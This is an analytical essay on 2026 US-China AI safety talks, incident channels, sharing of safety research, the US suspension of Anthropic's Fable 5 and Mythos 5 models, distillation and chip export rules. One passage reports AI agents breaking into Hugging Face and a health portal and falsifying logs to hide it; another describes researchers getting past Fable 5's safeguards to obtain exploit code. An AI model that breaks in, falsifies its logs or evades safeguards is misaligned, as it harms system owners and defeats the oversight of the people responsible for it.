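In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Neither has promised the other a model, its weights or the chips to run it. Before the two governments met in November, VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, reported that President Donald Trump did not want to share the American lead in AI and that experts did not expect the meeting to cover technological cooperation. At most, the two sides might exchange knowledge of how AI systems fail and how to test them, which would be closer to the American help with Soviet nuclear locks than to a joint laboratory.

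### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

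That November, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command systems, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mentions only human control over the decision to use the weapons. The narrower promise would still let either country use AI to interpret radar warnings, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

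The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president in January 2025, and Asia Society attributes its end mainly to how it was staffed. The Lima statement needed no staff, and Asia Society still counted it as the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI when they were preparing new talks. Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by then they had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

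### The agreements of May and September 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, only Bessent describes a protocol, while Guo speaks more broadly of developing and governing AI together, so the two governments had confirmed that they would hold talks but not what the talks would cover.

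On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi then visited the White House. According to China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

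The two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side. They had established a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese text. The White House also wrote "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept "AI."

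These September texts are the strongest evidence of what the two countries agreed, because each government published the commitment itself. They did not settle how the channel would work. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Washington still intended to propose such a system.

Both sides' interest in talking seems to depend partly on who they think is ahead. In May Bessent said that the United States had to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that Trump's confidence in the lead also makes him more willing to approve the talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough that weakened this confidence could threaten the talks, even if neither government's principles changed.

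### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the incident channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other. Both governments had already confirmed the channel, but the exchange of testing practices was Bessent's own forecast.

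Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese government's summary, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether technical staff exchanged testing methods there, as Bessent had expected.

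The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi's published words about human control are compatible with Bessent's account, though they do not mention the military.

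Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the agreement uncertain. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions." The first rule would bar a drone from ever choosing a target without a person, while the second might allow it if the strike counted as minor. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

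*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi would work together on moderate safety regulations. These remarks go further than anything the two governments have published together.

The meeting took place three days after Washington tightened limits on China's remote use of advanced chips, over Chinese objections. The talks went ahead despite this serious dispute, but it was a mild test because neither side had to give anything up to continue. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance offers little protection for a channel meant to last, since Trump has two years left in office and the Geneva talks ended with Biden's presidency.

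The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the main business left for that meeting, but does not list a further agreement on AI.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The September texts create the channel in one sentence, which does not specify what counts as an incident, who will operate the channel or what information will pass through it, though whether the channel worked would depend on these details.

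Recent events show why the two governments want to exchange AI safety information. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into its sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

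Experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested different triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An agent that broke into a government website but damaged nothing would therefore probably trigger a warning by Triolo's standard but not by Chan's.

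The Straits Times also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model would count. If it did, the United States might have to report the theft to the government it suspected of committing it. Shortly before the May summit, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the company would first have to notice and tell its own government. Triolo points out that both countries would need domestic rules requiring such reports. Someone in Washington would then have to decide whether the case was serious enough to call a person in Beijing who understood it. Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that a warning about nuclear command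 systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

Beijing would also have to believe what Washington said on the call. A government that had ordered the attack might describe it as an accident too, so Washington would need to offer evidence. The agent's logs might help, unless the agent had falsified them, but they could also reveal how the model worked or which security flaw it had used. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

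### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues published their assessment in April 2025, more than a year before the new talks. They assess each area of safety research against four risks:

- The work could advance the most capable AI in the world, because methods that make a model safer sometimes also make it more useful.
- It could help the rival more than the country that is ahead.
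- It could expose secrets outside AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They apply these to four areas and give no scores, only a division into less and more difficult ones.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Less difficult |
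| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One state shapes the standards to suit its own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful models | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Methods for finding a model's full ability also improve it | More difficult |

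Verification is easier to share because it can often be limited to checking a claim one side has already made. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The study suggests reducing the danger of hidden flaws by developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. But these tools are still immature, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

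Protocols carry little risk of leaks because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The study's examples include standards for which incidents to report, to whom and with what information. The September channel lacks these details, and the two governments could work on them without giving away much.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be harder, because it falls at least partly under evaluations. For evaluations, the study suggests that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, rather than its skill at cyberattacks.

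Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, is not among the four areas, but its risks would probably be mixed by the same criteria. A method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users would help both countries and need not reveal military secrets. But engineers who understand how a model reaches its answers may also find ways to make it more capable.

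The assessment covers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. A joint project on incident definitions may be safer than one on tests for biological weapons but prevent much less harm.

### Safety work in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thinks that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share selected warnings about new threats, along with methods for finding and reducing dangerous abilities. The official dialogue could handle the more sensitive subjects, and researchers outside government could handle the rest.

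Sheehan especially wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape its operators' control. He acknowledges that learning to test for an ability is close to learning to build it, so he would share only methods that improve safety far more than capability. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

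Bucknall and colleagues show why that balance is hard to judge. To find the most dangerous thing a model can do, testers try to draw out its best performance. One technique was to tell a model to "think step by step," which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some of their models.

Safety tests can also help a rival build dangerous models. Suppose an American laboratory has 200 tasks that measure whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid. A Chinese laboratory with those tasks could find out that its model was dangerous and hold it back, but it could also train the model to solve them all. Even without training on the tasks, its engineers could use them to measure their progress towards a model that can plan such an attack.

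Nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply Sheehan's example as a rule. A method that adds 2 percent to an American model's capability may add more to a Chinese model's, or may become more useful once engineers combine it with something else. Officials deciding whether to share the method would have to guess at these effects because they could not observe them.

Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if technical details seem too risky to share. This would be safer but would give the other side's engineers less to work with. Ding found a similar limit in the sharing of nuclear safety devices.

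The proposal has a second purpose that depends less on technical detail. Sheehan argues that without information about the other country's safeguards, leaders on each side will assume that the other is racing recklessly. American officials need not believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously," but they can ask detailed questions to learn whether their counterparts have thought about it. The answers would tell them little about what a private Chinese laboratory does, but could correct their worst guesses.

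Under Sheehan's approach, the United States and China would work on AI safety in parallel and owe each other nothing, so there would be little to breach. If the talks ended, each would keep what it had learned and its own reasons to make AI safer. But parallel work cannot stop a government from abandoning safety if it decides that safety is making it lose the race, and Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

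He also opposes letting China offer safety measures in return for chips, because a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would not make them work. His plan involves sharing methods without requiring restraint in return, unlike the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Global rules and the meaning of safety

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for coordination with Washington. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China also supports discussions within the United Nations about creating an international institution to govern AI.

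This difference partly reflects political principle, but each position also serves its government's interests. Common rules that slowed everyone down would set the leading country back more, and a UN body would give China more influence over American companies than it has now. Still, the Baruch Plan showed that a government that is ahead does not always reject international control. The two-country channel avoids the dispute because neither government has to accept the authority of a global body.

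A harder disagreement is over what makes a model safe. Sheehan explains that China's early AI rules focused on how AI creates and spreads information, to keep it from weakening the state's existing controls. A Chinese regulator might therefore consider a model unsafe if it gives certain political answers, even though many Americans would call withholding those answers censorship. Sheehan says parts of China's approach conflict with core American values on free speech, but he thinks Washington could learn from China's system for registering and testing models.

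Ideological differences complicate the advice to begin with less sensitive tests. Tests for false or biased content reveal few military secrets, but the two governments disagree about which political statements are false or biased. They agree much more readily that a model should not help terrorists make a pathogen, but a test for that ability could reveal dangerous information to the other side.

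Incident reports avoid much of the ideological disagreement, since both governments can recognize a hospital shutdown whatever they think about free speech. Chinese experts also favour limited cooperation. AI Safety China quotes a Tsinghua University specialist who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety evaluation, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. She warns that either government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That danger would be greater between governments that already distrust each other.

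## Foreign access to American AI models and chips

The American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk about AI, but companies already sell it across borders. Foreign customers use American models over the internet, rent American chips and buy some of them. No treaty obliges the American government to allow this. In June 2026, the government barred foreigners from two of the most advanced American models, with no exception for allies.

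### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to organisations that look for security flaws to repair them. There were about 50 of these organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

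On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg report, reprinted in News Times, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

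Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds his choice of legal authority odd. The letter cited a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet its restrictions applied worldwide. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

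The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, despite their agreements to share intelligence with Washington. The European Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners." Part of the problem for allies was that the order did not distinguish between them and other foreign countries.

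The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports, however, that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied British and Japanese users a capability they could have got from a Chinese model.

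On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Foreign organisations that had been due to use Mythos 5 were still waiting for access.

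Washington therefore settled the matter with an American company, and the published accounts do not attribute any part of the outcome to an allied government. When Britain lost access to American nuclear secrets, it could at least offer uranium. In the House of Lords, a minister answered questions about the suspension by saying that Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without," which would give it something to bargain with.

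American politics may also have contributed. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted the company. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so officials cannot have been worried only about Anthropic.

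Whether the order was lawful is still unclear. Export law covers the release of technology, but people who type questions into Fable 5 never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that they did not already cover it. Opponents of the order sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

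Anthropic had to obey before any judge could consider the question. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). In 1946, by contrast, Congress had to pass a law to cut off Britain's access to nuclear secrets.

### What Washington can take back

Hosted models are only one of the ways in which foreigners get American AI, and the easiest for Washington to shut off.

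| Channel | What the giver can stop | What the receiver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | All further use, within hours | The answers it already has |
| Rented compute | Further computing time | Any model it has trained |
| Exported chips | The next delivery | The chips, until they fail or fall behind |
| Published weights | The release of later models | The model and every copy |

The effect of cutting off a foreign company's access to chips depends on when it happens, much as the effect of the Soviet engineers' departure from China did in 1960. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia for three months to train a model. If the data centre's owner ends the contract after two months, the company has a partly trained model that it can finish elsewhere. By the fourth month, it has already copied the finished weights to its own machines.

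A buyer of chips is in much the same position as Iran with its F-14s, although chips need less upkeep than fighter aircraft and go out of date sooner.

Reddie observes that even the Biden administration's planned export control on model weights exempted openly published models, because no one can contain them once they are released. The Trump administration never enforced that control, and its chip rule of November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American law now has no standing restriction written specifically for model weights, although another letter like Lutnick's could impose one on a particular company.

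Chinese companies also publish weights that Western companies can download. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap between open models and the best closed American ones. A German firm with a copy can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that American officials have discussed restricting Chinese models and that developers in China worry about a ban. A ban could stop American companies from using the models openly, but they would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

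The June order made this more attractive to America's allies. A somewhat weaker model that no foreign government can switch off may suit a hospital better than the best model on the market. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes European researchers who disagree about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should secure access by contract, backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. A contract would not have overridden Lutnick's letter, but a trade threat might have made him hesitate to send it. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen says nobody should count on companies to keep publishing model weights.

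### What distillation saves from a cut-off

Fable 5 was available for three days before the suspension. A laboratory that collected a million answers a day to distil it would have had three million to train on while the model was offline.

The copier would have lost the chance to query the original model further. Distillation works best when engineers can find where their copy is weak and query the original again on those subjects. The copier would also have missed any new abilities in the original's successor. A cut-off therefore leaves it with a useful model that grows out of date unless its own researchers can improve it.

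Filters can limit what a laboratory learns from a model it is trying to copy while it still has access. When Fable 5 now blocks a request related to hacking, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. A laboratory trying to copy Fable's skill at finding software flaws would therefore get many of its answers from Opus. Filters work less well for ordinary abilities such as writing code, because paying customers want the same answers as the copier.

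Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models in this way. Shortly before the May summit, the White House went further and alleged industrial-scale theft. Anthropic's accusations deserve attention because it has records of who asked its models what, but it also competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on China. A Chinese model's strength does not in itself prove extraction, since engineers in China also publish original research, and two good models trained on similar text often give similar answers.

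Distillation also provides the best argument for treating hosted access as an export, because someone abroad can reproduce part of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, a court would probably not accept this argument. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation would not make every conversation with a model an export.

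### From the H200 licences to the November rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. Until then officials had refused such sales by default. From 15 January 2026 they reviewed each application individually under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

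The conditions were strict:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American users. If Nvidia had sold 200,000 H200s for use at home, up to 100,000 could go to China.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on American soil.
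- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Foreign-made chips tested in the United States also pass through American customs, where a new 25 percent tariff applies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be how the government collects its share, since the law forbids it to charge for export licences.

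Exports under the new policy have been small, but Chinese companies had also been renting remote access to American chips from data centres in Southeast Asia since Washington first restricted sales in 2022. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The Commerce Department acted against these rentals on 16 November with a new rule, which took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies worldwide and covers companies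 outside China whose ultimate owner is Chinese.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies with data centres there are exempt if they report on them. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning and resolve it before shipping anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

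The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to work together, but it could work well for running a model that is already trained.

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre in Thailand starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, the owner must get permission even if the chips arrived years ago. Owners who already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or risk restrictions on future exports. Washington relies on this threat because it cannot shut down the machines in a Thai data centre itself. The threat should work on a business that needs new chips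 every year or two, but less well on one whose owner plans to sell it.

In January, Washington made it easier to place chips inside China, where it can never recover them. In November, it restricted rentals, which it could have ended later. Judged only by what Washington can take back, rentals should have had the looser rules. The main justification for treating them more strictly is that foreign data centres may offer better chips than the H200. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China. The claim needs independent confirmation.

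Ideology helps explain why China is on the restricted list, but not why the restrictions loosened and then tightened within a year, since China's political system was the same in November as in January. By November, there was new evidence that Chinese companies could get around the controls, and the appearance of Kimi K3 had made their progress harder to dismiss. The January terms suggest that money also mattered.

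### How far behind China is

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, each found gaps of some months between models. Bessent has said that Chinese chips are many years behind. Both can be true because a Chinese laboratory can train on American chips it has bought or rented, learn from published research and distil American models. Its models may therefore be much better than Chinese-made chips alone would allow.

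Even the measured gap between models depends on how they are compared. On the software flaws in the Amazon report, Anthropic found no gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7. But the test was easy, since every model Anthropic tried, including a much smaller one of its own, could write the one piece of attack code. Comparisons of publicly sold models can err in the other direction, because a company may be holding back a stronger one. A laboratory that matches its rival's best model six months later may still be unable to serve nearly as many users.

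If the models are what matters, Washington would give up only some months of its lead by sharing one, and China would gain little more than it could soon build itself. This helps the case for Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, which is strongest when neither country is far ahead. It weakens the case for offering China knowledge in exchange for restraint, since in Stafford and Trager's model a country that close behind would rather compete. Sharing safety methods also becomes more urgent. If an American model can help design a pathogen today, a Chinese one may be able to within the year, and Americans would want its developers to know how to test for that.

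A government that puts more weight on chips, by contrast, could expect China to fall further behind as models need more computing power, so it would see little reason to offer a joint laboratory now. In its view, splitting compute equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would give away a lead of many years rather than some months. Chips would also be the most valuable thing Washington could trade for inspections or restraint, and Belfield's plan is based on such a trade.

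The November rule will help show which measure is the better guide. If Chinese models depend heavily on rented American chips, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen after the rule takes effect, though not immediately, because laboratories keep the models they have already trained and existing customers have 90 days' grace. If the gap stays at some months through 2027 despite effective enforcement, Chinese laboratories will have shown that they can keep up with fewer American chips, and a lead in chips will be worth less to Washington, both as protection and as something to trade.
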